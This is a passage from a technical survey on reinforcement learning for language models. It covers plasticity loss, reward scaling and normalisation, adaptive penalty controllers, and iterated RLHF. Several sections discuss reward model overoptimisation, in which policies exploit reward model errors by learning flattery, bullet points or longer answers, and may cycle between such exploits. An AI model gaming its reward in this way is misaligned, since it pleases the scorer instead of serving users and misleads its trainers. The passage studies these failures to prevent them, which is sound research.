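Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested methods for preserving plasticity on three simulated control tasks with random noise in the observations and actions. The methods helped on the two harder tasks, but resets combined with layer normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the most difficult noisy settings, unstable value learning was a bigger problem than plasticity loss. A critic that fails after a reward change may therefore need more stable targets instead of a fresh network.

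Language models are far larger than the networks in Lyle and colleagues' experiments, but their size may only postpone plasticity loss. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained GPT-style models on text and found that larger models could train on more tokens before plasticity loss set in, but doubling a model's size less than doubled that number of tokens. The study did not involve reinforcement learning, and it does not show whether plasticity loss sets in during the much shorter reinforcement-learning stage of a typical language model.

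Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a language model to imitate example answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this change of objective in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They found that models with too much fine-tuning often improved little during reinforcement learning, and they attribute this to lost plasticity, although the models' habits may also contribute. Their remedy combines the fine-tuned model with its earlier base version and resets selected neurons, which keeps much of what the model learned from the examples. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a similar compromise for when a policy trained on stored data starts to collect its own. The method trains a fresh, partly frozen network to imitate the old policy.

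Both methods avoid a full reset of the policy, which would be impractical for a language model because no replay buffer could restore what it learned in pretraining. The critic is easier to replace. A team can check whether it needs replacing by adapting Lyle and colleagues' test. The team trains the current critic and a new one, built from the pretrained model with a fresh value head, on the same newly scored answers for the same number of updates, then compares their errors on unseen prompts. If the current critic does at least as well, it only needs refitting. If the new one does clearly better, the team can switch to it and leave the policy as it is.

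## Reward scale, normalisation and penalty weights

When a new reward model raises every score by the same amount, the critic has to relearn its value estimates, but the best policy stays the same. Changing the gaps between scores has a longer-lasting effect, because the gaps determine how far the policy moves from its reference model. Engineers respond by normalising rewards or adjusting the penalty weights automatically, but both remedies also change the reward the policy trains on.

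### Offset and spread

Reward models can rank answers identically but differ in spread (the size of the gaps between scores) and offset (their zero point). The offset can also vary from prompt to prompt, because Bradley-Terry training compares only answers to the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) fixes the offset by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls them towards opposite sides of zero.

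The spread of rewards depends on the data. If 75% of labellers prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. If 90% prefer it, the gap is 2.20, so more consistent labels can double the spread without changing the ranking. If the labellers always agree, no finite gap fits best, and longer training keeps widening the gap. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), each pair's weight in the update is 1 − σ(gap). This weight falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to about 0.02 at a gap of 4, so the widening slows but never stops.

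Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings to measure how much their scores differ by chance. The scores lie on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the median variance across models was 4.44 for the preferred answer's score, but only 0.01 for the gap between the two answers' scores. Almost all the difference between models was therefore a shift shared by both scores. Swapping one of these models for another would typically move a score by about 3 points and leave the gap nearly unchanged. On ordinary chat the variances were 3.81 and 1.38, so the gap also varied between models.

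A prompt's offset, meaning its average reward score, can carry useful information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to pick the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's offset, estimated from separate reference answers, lowered the average rating of the chosen answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The paper tested data selection, not reinforcement learning, but many teams use the same reward model for both. A team that removes offsets for training should keep the raw scores for filtering data.

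### Doubling the reward has the effect of halving β

The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), so doubling every reward has the same effect on that policy as halving β.

| Reward gap | β | Odds of the better answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | e² ≈ 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.5 | e⁴ ≈ 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.25 | e⁴ ≈ 55 to 1 | 98% |

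A change of scale affects rare answers more. If the better answer starts at 1%, its probability rises to 7% with a reward gap of 1 and to 36% with a gap of 2. A rare kind of answer that the reward model scores too highly can therefore become common after the scale changes, even if the old and new reward models make the same mistake.

Reward scale also affects the size of each update. Most teams train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam seemed to cancel much of the effect of reward scale in game-playing agents with a single value output. But the cancellation takes time. With Adam's usual settings, if a steady gradient suddenly doubles, the steps are about 80% larger after 20 updates and still nearly 20% larger after 1,000. Adam also rescales the reward and KL gradients together, so it can't restore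 the balance between them.

### Running mean and variance

A running normaliser subtracts an estimated mean m from each reward and divides by an estimated standard deviation s. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, update these estimates with each new value Y:

m ← (1 − b)·m + b·Y, ν ← (1 − b)·ν + b·Y², s² = ν − m²

A constant b keeps the normaliser responsive, unlike an average over the whole history.

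Suppose the old rewards had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, b = 0.01, and each update averages over a large batch. The table shows the standard deviation of the normalised rewards, which should be 1, after each of two changes to the rewards.

| Updates since the change | All gaps double | All scores rise by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.61 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1.17 | 0.57 |
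| 300 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

When the gaps between scores double, the KL penalty is too weak for the first hundred updates or so. The second column shows that a uniform rise in scores makes the penalty too strong, which is more surprising because such a rise should be harmless. While the normalisation estimates mix old and new scores, the difference between the two levels inflates the estimated variance. This shrinks rewards to almost half their proper size, which has the same effect as nearly doubling β.

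A chart of normalised rewards hides both events, as well as real improvement in the policy, because its average returns to 0 whatever happens. A team needs to log the raw reward, m and s as well.

### Clipping

Clipping changes the reward function by replacing any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. The Atari agent DQN clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, so in *Ms. Pac-Man* it earned the same for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet. When van Hasselt and colleagues removed the clipping and normalised the critic's targets instead, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of 57 games but substantially worse on some others, so clipping sometimes helps. In *Time Pilot*, for example, the unclipped agent pursued a valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot everything that moved and scored more in the long run.

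A clipping limit chosen for an old reward model can remove differences between a new model's scores. With a limit of 5, answers that score 6 and 9 both earn 5, and a group of such answers gives no training signal. The clipped reward then levels off, as it would if the policy had stopped improving. Tracking the share of rewards that hit a limit would reveal the cause.

PPO code often contains a second limit of this kind. The example code in Lambert's *Lecture 4* clips the critic's new predictions to within eps of its earlier ones, and uses the same symbol for the limit on the policy's probability ratio, where eps is 0.2. Unlike the ratio, the predictions are in units of reward. If the reward jumps by 2.0, the critic can move only about 0.2 per batch of answers, so it needs at least about ten batches to catch up, however high its learning rate. If a new reward model's scores have ten times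 the spread, the same limit is ten times tighter relative to them.

### PopArt

PopArt, the method in the 2016 paper, normalises the critic's training targets and leaves the reward alone. The last layer of the critic produces a normalised output, w·h(x) + b₀, where h(x) stands for the features computed by the earlier layers. The prediction in units of reward is s·(w·h(x) + b₀) + m. Whenever the statistics change from m and s to m' and s', PopArt rescales the last layer so that every prediction stays the same:

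w' = (s/s')·w, b₀' = (s·b₀ + m − m')/s'

For example, with m = 0 and s = 1, a normalised output of 0.5 gives a prediction of 0.5. If the statistics become m' = 3 and s' = 2 without the correction, the prediction changes to 2×0.5 + 3 = 4. With the correction, the normalised output becomes −1.25 and the prediction is still 0.5.

van Hasselt and colleagues tested what happens without this correction. A small network learned to predict numbers up to 1,023, but one target in every thousand was 65,535. Normalisation alone allowed faster learning, but each large target moved the statistics and so spoiled the predictions for all the ordinary inputs. PopArt avoided these errors. On Atari games, it also kept the typical size of the gradients within a factor of 100 across 95% of games, compared with a factor of more than a million for unclipped rewards without it.

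After a reward change, PopArt preserves the critic's outdated predictions exactly, so the critic adjusts gradually but its predictions are no less wrong to begin with. If every score has risen by 3, normalisation without this correction would do better, because the rise in m would raise all the predictions too. PopArt's advantage is that it limits the size of the normalised targets. With a step size of 0.01 for the statistics, none can exceed about 10 in absolute value. The critic's loss in normalised units can therefore look ordinary even after rewards have grown tenfold, so a team should also log the error in units of reward.

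### Normalising on reference outputs

In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI normalised their reward model before using it, so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on answers from the reference model. If a team repeats this for every new reward model on the same stored answers, the new scores have the right scale from the first update.

This scale is right only for answers like the reference model's. If a new reward model has the same spread as the old one on those answers but twice the spread on the current policy's answers, the effective β still halves. A single mean also can't remove offsets that differ by prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that per-prompt averages were sensitive to the choice of reference answers, and that using references from one model family instead of two lowered the quality of the selected answers by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points.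 The normalised scores don't show how much the raw scale moved between versions, so the team should save the two constants with each reward model and rescore some recent answers with both versions.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO normalises rewards within each group of answers by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Doubling every reward therefore leaves the advantages unchanged, starting with the first batch after the change. The doubling doesn't show up in logs of the advantages, because each group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 by construction.

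Whether this normalisation protects the KL penalty depends on where the code applies the penalty. Lambert shows both common arrangements. In GRPO, the penalty is usually a separate term in the loss, so the division fixes its weight relative to the advantages. In PPO, the code subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing and normalising the advantages. Doubling the reward model's scores therefore halves the penalty's relative weight, and normalising the advantages afterwards can't restore it.

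Dividing by the standard deviation can also change the balance between terms in the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and half the answers are correct. The standard deviation is 0.5, so a correct answer's advantage is 2.0 higher than a wrong one's. A team then adds an independent style score with a standard deviation of 2. The total now has a standard deviation of about 2.06, so the difference due to correctness falls by about three quarters, to 0.49, even though the coefficient on correctness hasn't changed.

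The formula also magnifies small differences when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. Rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1, so small errors in the reward model can count as much as real differences in quality. If all the rewards are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Lambert lists the resulting invalid numbers as a common silent bug, and the example code avoids them by adding 0.0001 to the denominator.

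Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, normalised each group's rewards and then limited them further with the function tanh, which compresses them into the range from −1 to 1. An answer three standard deviations above the mean then counts only 1.3 times as much as an answer one standard deviation above it. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the best checkpoint before training collapsed came at step 550 without this treatment and at step 950 with it. The score on a chat benchmark rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without the treatment, and a run that omitted it along with two other stabilising measures scored slightly higher. The compression seems to be a remedy for noisy rewards and not something every run needs.

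### Lost and mismatched statistics

A normaliser's statistics are often stored separately from the network weights, so a checkpoint that saves only the weights loses them. Gymnasium's warning that a new wrapper scales rewards incorrectly therefore also applies to a job that restarts with a new wrapper. If raw rewards have a standard deviation of 50 and the restarted normaliser begins with s = 1, the first rewards are up to 50 times too large.

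With PopArt, a restart can also corrupt the critic. Suppose m = 200 and s = 50, and the critic's normalised output for some state is 0.4, so its prediction is 220. If the job reloads the network but resets m to 0 and s to 1, the prediction becomes 0.4. The output-preserving step doesn't prevent this, because it runs only when the code updates the statistics, and the restart resets them without running an update.

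Parallel workers can also scale the same reward differently. If one worker estimates s = 1 and another s = 4, a raw reward of 4 becomes 4 on the first and 1 on the second, and the policy learns mostly from the first. The workers should pool their statistics by adding up their counts, sums and sums of squares. Averaging their variances would ignore the differences between their means. For example, two workers with equal sample counts, means of 0 and 6, and a variance of 1 each have a pooled variance of 10.

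### Penalty weights that adjust themselves

A controller measures something and adjusts a setting to hold the measurement near a target. Ziegler and colleagues used one to choose β. After each batch, it compared the policy's KL divergence from the reference model with a target:

β ← β·(1 + 0.1·e), with e = KL/target − 1, limited to ±0.2

If the reward's scale doubles, the policy drifts too far, and the adaptive KL controller raises the penalty weight β until the divergence returns to its target, at which point β has also doubled. This takes at least 35 updates, because β can grow by at most 2% per update. Afterwards the KL chart looks normal, and only the chart of β shows that the scale changed. If the controller is combined with a running normaliser, β can swing unnecessarily, rising while the normalised rewards are too large and falling again as the normaliser adapts.

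The policy's total reward includes the penalty, so every adjustment of β changes it, even if the reward model is frozen. The same is true of Lagrange multipliers, which engineers use to keep some average cost, such as a robot's collisions, below a limit d. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the multiplier λ follows the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I·(cost − d))

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this way of updating the penalty weight λ is integral control, because λ is a running total of past violations. λ grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so it is near its highest when the cost gets back to the limit. The excessive penalty then drives the cost far below the limit, λ shrinks too much, and the cost rises again.

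Their remedy adds a proportional term, which responds to the present violation, and a derivative term, which responds to a rising cost. Together with the integral term, these make up PID control. To see the effect of the proportional term in a toy example, suppose the cost is steady when the multiplier λ is 2, and each update changes the cost by 2 − λ. λ starts at 2. One controller uses only an integral term with a gain of 0.25, and a second also adds half the current violation to λ.

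| Update | Cost above limit, integral only | Cost above limit, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| 6 | −4.1 | −0.6 |
| 8 | −1.7 | 0.0 |

### Tests of damped controllers

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot with the plain multiplier in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, where simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of integral gains. Raising the integral gain alone also damped the cost, but λ then swung between extremes and the robots learned less of the task. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the example they show.

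The same paper shows that if rewards grow tenfold, the correct λ does too, and the controller behaves as if its gains were a tenth as large. Scaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient made learning curves nearly identical for rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. A team that replaces its reward model but keeps a tuned multiplier needs either this correction or new gains.

Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) compared it with the plain rule on eight tasks with ten seeds each. Neither was consistently better, and the ranking changed with the cost limit, even within one task. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often training violated the limit. The paper's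 own method, ADRC, estimates how the cost is drifting and gradually lowers the limit from the policy's initial cost to the final target. The table gives violation rates in percent for PPO and for DDPG, an off-policy algorithm.

| Algorithm and task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box | 68 ± 19 | 62 ± 11 | 42 ± 15 |
| PPO, driving to a goal | 81 ± 19 | 72 ± 25 | 47 ± 22 |
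| DDPG, pushing a box | 66 ± 5 | 52 ± 0.1 | 47 ± 2 |
| DDPG, driving to a goal | 71 ± 9 | 72 ± 4 | 68 ± 6 |

PID's advantage with PPO is smaller than the variation between runs. Much of ADRC's gain seems to come from the gradual limit. In a separate PPO test on the driving task, removing this limit raised violations from 33% to 65%.

A policy also faces a large initial violation when a team tightens a limit halfway through training. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the integral term grows rapidly when the initial violation is large, and replaces the running total with a weighted average of recent violations. This prevents the build-up, but the average falls to zero once the policy obeys the limit, so the penalty disappears and the cost can rise again. Stooke and colleagues keep the full integral because it eliminates lasting violations.

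Solving for the best penalty multiplier λ at each step would make it jump between zero and its maximum. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that for a fixed policy the multiplier's objective is λ(d − c), where c is the policy's average cost and d is the cost limit. This is linear in λ, so its minimum is always at one end of the allowed range. The paper adds a quadratic term so that λ changes continuously with c.

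The choice of optimiser can also make a controller ineffective. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* updated its multiplier, λ, with Adam, which divides the violation by its estimated size. The first step was therefore the same size for a tiny violation as for a huge one, and the multiplier had a negligible effect in the paper's experiments. Plotting λ beside the cost would show such a problem early. So would plotting λ times the average cost, which gives the penalty in the same units as the reward.

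## Reward models retrained between rounds of RLHF

Rescaling a new reward model's scores to match the old scale keeps the KL penalty at its intended strength, but the retrained model also ranks some answers differently, which is the purpose of retraining in iterated RLHF. In the most thorough experiment on repeated retraining, it reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. The outcome depended heavily on which comparisons the researchers kept and which policy they trained next.

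### One round

A round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes at least two answers to each prompt in a set.
2. People, or a model standing in for them, choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The team trains a new reward model on these comparisons, alone or together with earlier ones.
4. The team picks a starting policy, such as the supervised model from before reinforcement learning or the policy from the last round.
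5. Reinforcement learning optimises that policy against the new reward model, and the result writes the answers for the next round.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. When the reward predictor learned only from comparisons collected early in training, with none added later, the agent playing Pong, a table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. The likely reason is that a beginner's clips contain many lost points and few won ones, so the predictor learns little from them about scoring.

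In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, so the reward kept changing. They chose policy-gradient methods because they expected them to be more robust to these changes. For simulated robots, they also adjusted the bonus for varied actions, because an agent that explores too little may never find the behaviour that a new reward favours.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the cycle to Anthropic's language models. They mixed new comparisons with their existing data, then trained new reward models and policies, on a schedule that *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as roughly weekly. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset. Meta's Llama 2 project also iterated,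 and kept its original 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the training data throughout. As *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes, neither project fully published its data and training details, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the procedure mattered.

### Four rounds under controlled conditions

Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested those parts separately in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers and supplied the gold score. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran nearly every configuration for four rounds with eight random seeds, though one had only four seeds.

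In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score even at that distance, whichever comparisons their reward model had trained on. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and all still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

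| Choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling was best |
| Reward model | Latest; average score of all models; lowest score; averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | Supervised model; last policy; a blend of weights | Supervised model was most robust |

Pooling was already ahead in the second round, and its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, however, the pooled dataset held comparisons from four collections of 1,000 prompts, four times as much data as the latest round alone. The fixed-size sample from all four rounds only slightly outperformed the latest round's data, so most of the benefit of pooling seems to come from having more comparisons, and less from keeping old ones. With pooling, the compute needed to train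 the reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Combining reward models is an alternative to pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the weights of all the models so far did about as well as using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score improved results substantially, and by the fourth round both methods approached the results of pooling the data. Both methods require every reward model to score every answer, so the fourth round needs four times as much scoring. Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the models share a scale and a zero point.

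Wolf and colleagues found that, with the same sampling of comparisons, restarting each round from the supervised model worked better than continuing from the last policy. The restarted policy improved in every round. The continued policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to reward.

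The blend started each round from weights between the previous round's starting and final weights. It improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but it did not correct the runs that had overoptimised most severely. Restarting from the supervised model also has a drawback, because the policy has to relearn in each round what it had learned well in the previous one. Wolf and colleagues suggest that this may limit how far the policy can eventually improve.

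### When the reference model moves

In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, when a policy continued from the previous round, the KL penalty used the policy at the start of the current round as its reference model. The policy's drift therefore accumulated across rounds, and it began later rounds far from the supervised model.

The formula for the best policy shows how this can preserve an old error. If each round optimises fully and then becomes the reference for the next, the policy after two rounds is

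π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)·exp(r₂(x,y)/β) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp((r₁(x,y) + r₂(x,y))/β)

Let π₀ be the supervised model, and r₁ and r₂ the two reward models. Suppose r₁ scores a flattering answer 2 points higher than an equally good plain one, r₂ scores them equally, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.5. The sum r₁ + r₂ is still 2 points higher for the flattering answer, so its odds against the plain answer remain e⁴ (about 55) times those under π₀. To undo the error, r₂ would have to score the flattering answer 2 points too low. If the reference had stayed at π₀, the best policy under r₂ would give the two answers the same odds as π₀.

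A moving reference also weakens the penalty, even if the reward model never changes. After three full rounds with the same r, the exponent is 3r/β, as if β had been a third as large. A team that wants to continue from its last policy can avoid both effects by keeping the supervised model as the reference. Wolf and colleagues changed the starting policy and the reference together, so their results don't show how much each contributed to the failure. Their β was also only 0.0001, which allows a policy to drift very far within a single round.

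### Forgotten errors and cycling exploits

A reward model trained only on the latest comparisons may lose what it learned from earlier ones. In a hypothetical example, an untrained reward model tends to overrate flattery and bullet points, and every round starts from the supervised model, which rarely uses either.

| Round | Source of the newest comparisons | Outcome with the latest data only | Outcome with pooled data |
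|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised model | Policy learns flattery | Policy learns flattery |
| 2 | Flattering policy | Policy switches to bullet points | Policy switches to bullet points |
| 3 | Policy that uses bullet points | Policy returns to flattery | Policy learns neither |

The third round's comparisons contain almost no flattery, so they don't correct the reward model's original tendency to favor it. The pooled data also include the second round's comparisons, which correct that tendency.

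The direct evidence for forgetting is weaker than this argument suggests. One reason for doubt is the small gap between the fixed-size sample and the latest data in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, by Etienne Gauthier, Francis Bach and Michael Jordan, reports a further test in simulation. A policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space while a small neural network learned to predict their true value from the policy's choices. When the network kept only the latest 50 samples, the policy ended far from the best point after 4,000 rounds. Keeping 500 samples didn't reliably help, but keeping all of them, 20,000 by the end, brought the policy close to the best point.

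This result is consistent with forgetting, but again the larger dataset may have helped just because it was larger. Widening the network's two layers from 32 to 256 units also largely eliminated the failure, even with only 50 samples in memory. A reward model with enough capacity may therefore need less old data, at least in a problem this simple.

These experiments provide no direct evidence that policies cycle between exploits. Gauthier and colleagues describe informally how a policy could move to a new region that the reward model overrates before retraining has corrected the last one. Wolf and colleagues also raise the possibility of a recurring cycle, but they measured scores and KL divergence without identifying which tricks the policy used. Cycling would produce some overoptimisation in every round, but so would a single trick that retraining never fully corrected.

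Theory doesn't rule out cycling. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model, one that wouldn't change if retrained on the answers it induces. One of the theorem's conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in those answers. Policy optimisation generally breaks this condition. With β = 0.0001, raising one answer's score by 0.001 multiplies its odds under the best policy by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

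A team could test for both problems directly by keeping a fixed set of answers that use known exploits, each paired with an honest answer to the same prompt. If a new reward model scores an exploit above its paired honest answer and the previous model didn't, retraining has erased something the previous model had learned.

New comparisons can also be uninformative. If every answer from the current policy has the same flaw, no pair compares an answer with the flaw to one without it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports this for a bias that RLHF amplified. Each round collected rankings on 2,560 new prompts, pooled them with the earlier data and restarted training from the initial policy. The previous round's best policy showed the bias in nearly every answer, so both answers in most new pairs were biased. These pairs diluted the older ones in which only the preferred answer was biased, and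 later rounds amplified the bias less but also improved the policy's win rate less.

Including answers from other policies restores some of the contrast between answers. Bai and colleagues deployed several policy snapshots at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training, to keep their data varied.

### What simulated raters leave untested

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's judgements are correct by definition, so every new comparison brings the reward model closer to the truth. Human labellers make mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit those too. If labellers tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, retraining reproduces that preference in the reward model, and pooling the data strengthens it. Labellers may also disagree or change their standards from one week to the next, so that old comparisons conflict with new ones.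 The simulation has a single rater with constant standards, which favours pooling.

The models' sizes also limit the conclusions. Both reward models were smaller than the 410-million-parameter policy they scored, whereas some industrial reward models are several times larger than the policy. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work in which policy size did not affect the shape of the overoptimisation curve, which gives some support for using a small policy. But nobody has repeated the comparison of starting policies at the scale of a commercial assistant, where restarting would discard training that cost far more.

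### A stronger reward model instead of more rounds

Teams can also train a better reward model at the start and never retrain it. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs and kept each one frozen during RLHF.

Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model was unstable. The first run, which already had a KL penalty, reached its best checkpoint at step 350 before collapsing. The researchers then averaged the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so that long answers counted no more than short ones. This moved the best checkpoint to step 550, and compressing the rewards, as described earlier, moved it to step 950. Between the first run and the last, the score on a chat benchmark rose from 46.6 to 50.8, and the score corrected for style rose from 43.1 to 45.8.

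Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model needed none of these measures, but that test also used a different and stronger policy, so the larger reward model may not have been the cause. A separate comparison is more convincing because the same 7-billion-parameter policy was trained with the same recipe against reward models of different sizes. Training against the largest gave the best chat score after correction for style, and about 3 points higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than training against the smallest. Policies trained against the smallest tended to raise their reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest.

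Standard tests of reward models would not have predicted such a large effect. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.0% and the 72-billion-parameter model 95.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that how easily a reward model can be exploited matters more than small gains on this nearly saturated test.

They also reduced drift by using only prompts from the reward model's training data, because prompts unlike those often led to instability or collapse. The policy's answers can still become unlike the answers in that data.

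The reward model stayed frozen in all of these runs, so they can't show whether retraining is better. But they show that a strong frozen model can be enough for several hundred steps, such as the roughly 800 in NVIDIA's final RLHF stage. A larger reward model also helps when a team retrains, as the 160-million-parameter reward models and Gauthier and colleagues' wider network showed. This agrees with the earlier argument from covariate shift.

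A 72-billion-parameter reward model needs a lot of compute for every score, while retraining needs new labels and further runs of reinforcement learning. None of these papers compares the two approaches with equal budgets, which would be the most useful experiment.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Some recent methods adjust the reward model to the current policy without new labels. Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama propose one in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the weight is

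w = π_now(y₁|x)·π_now(y₂|x) / (π_old(y₁|x)·π_old(y₂|x))

The method retrains the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples. It then resets the critic and the optimiser, makes the current policy the new KL reference and continues training.

In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the three-stage method raised the win rate against reference summaries from PPO's 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and GRPO, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. A larger reward model judged these results. In another test, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the outcome, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

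An ablation on the smaller policy, with one seed per version, suggests that much of the gain came from the moving reference:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with critic and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference without changing the reward model accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Lowering PPO's β also helped, but less than the full method. Exact weights would vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which made them nearly equal. A pair that has become a million times less likely under the current policy gets about 0.986 times the weight of a pair whose probability hasn't changed. The ablation didn't include retraining the reward model without weights, so we can't tell from it how much the weighting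 contributes.

A moving reference helped in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, but the policies that used one in Wolf and colleagues' experiment did worst. One possible reason is that Ackermann and colleagues used a β of 0.05, 500 times the value Wolf and colleagues used, although the two studies' reward scales may differ. A policy that has stayed close to its reference can gain from more freedom, while one that has already overoptimised needs to move back towards its reference.

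The experiments also conflict on how often to retrain. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a baseline that collects new comparisons for 400 batches at a time, then restarts both models and trains them on all the data. It notes that shorter periods improve the results but require training new models more often. Ackermann and colleagues got better results from longer periods. They attribute this to the critic, which they reset at each change and which is then inaccurate for a while. They also collect no new comparisons, so they benefit less from retraining sooner.

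### Using the policy's own signals

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally while processing an answer. Their method, R2M, freezes the reward model's main network and, at every training step, updates the final scoring layer and a small module that reads the hidden states. R2M needs no new labels because it treats the highest-scoring answer in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. A second training term widens the gaps between scores.

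The table gives win rates with GRPO, corrected for length in the dialogue task.

| Reward model | Dialogue, 8-billion-parameter policy | Summarisation, 2.8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Trained further before RLHF, then frozen | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

R2M did best on both tasks. In summarisation, however, the two simpler ways of training the reward model further did 8 to 9 points worse than leaving it unchanged, so an update can do more harm than the drift it is meant to correct.

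The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% for the original model to 78.6% after training with the 8-billion-parameter policy, even though the training labels came from its own scores. Such labels would seem unable to correct its mistakes, because if it ranks a flattering answer highest, the update makes it more confident in that ranking. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the information in the hidden states, and replacing these with random noise removed the gains. The test used the same dataset that supplied the training prompts, so it is weak evidence about unfamiliar exploits. Wider score gaps also weaken the KL penalty in methods that don't rescale their advantages, and R2M's policies did move further from the reference model.

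Gauthier and colleagues change the policy's objective instead. Their argument is that ordinary training ignores how the policy's answers will affect the next reward model, so it exploits errors that retraining may then reinforce. They add a correction based on how the last retraining changed each score. In its simplest form, the correction is

r_new(x,y) − r_previous(x,y)

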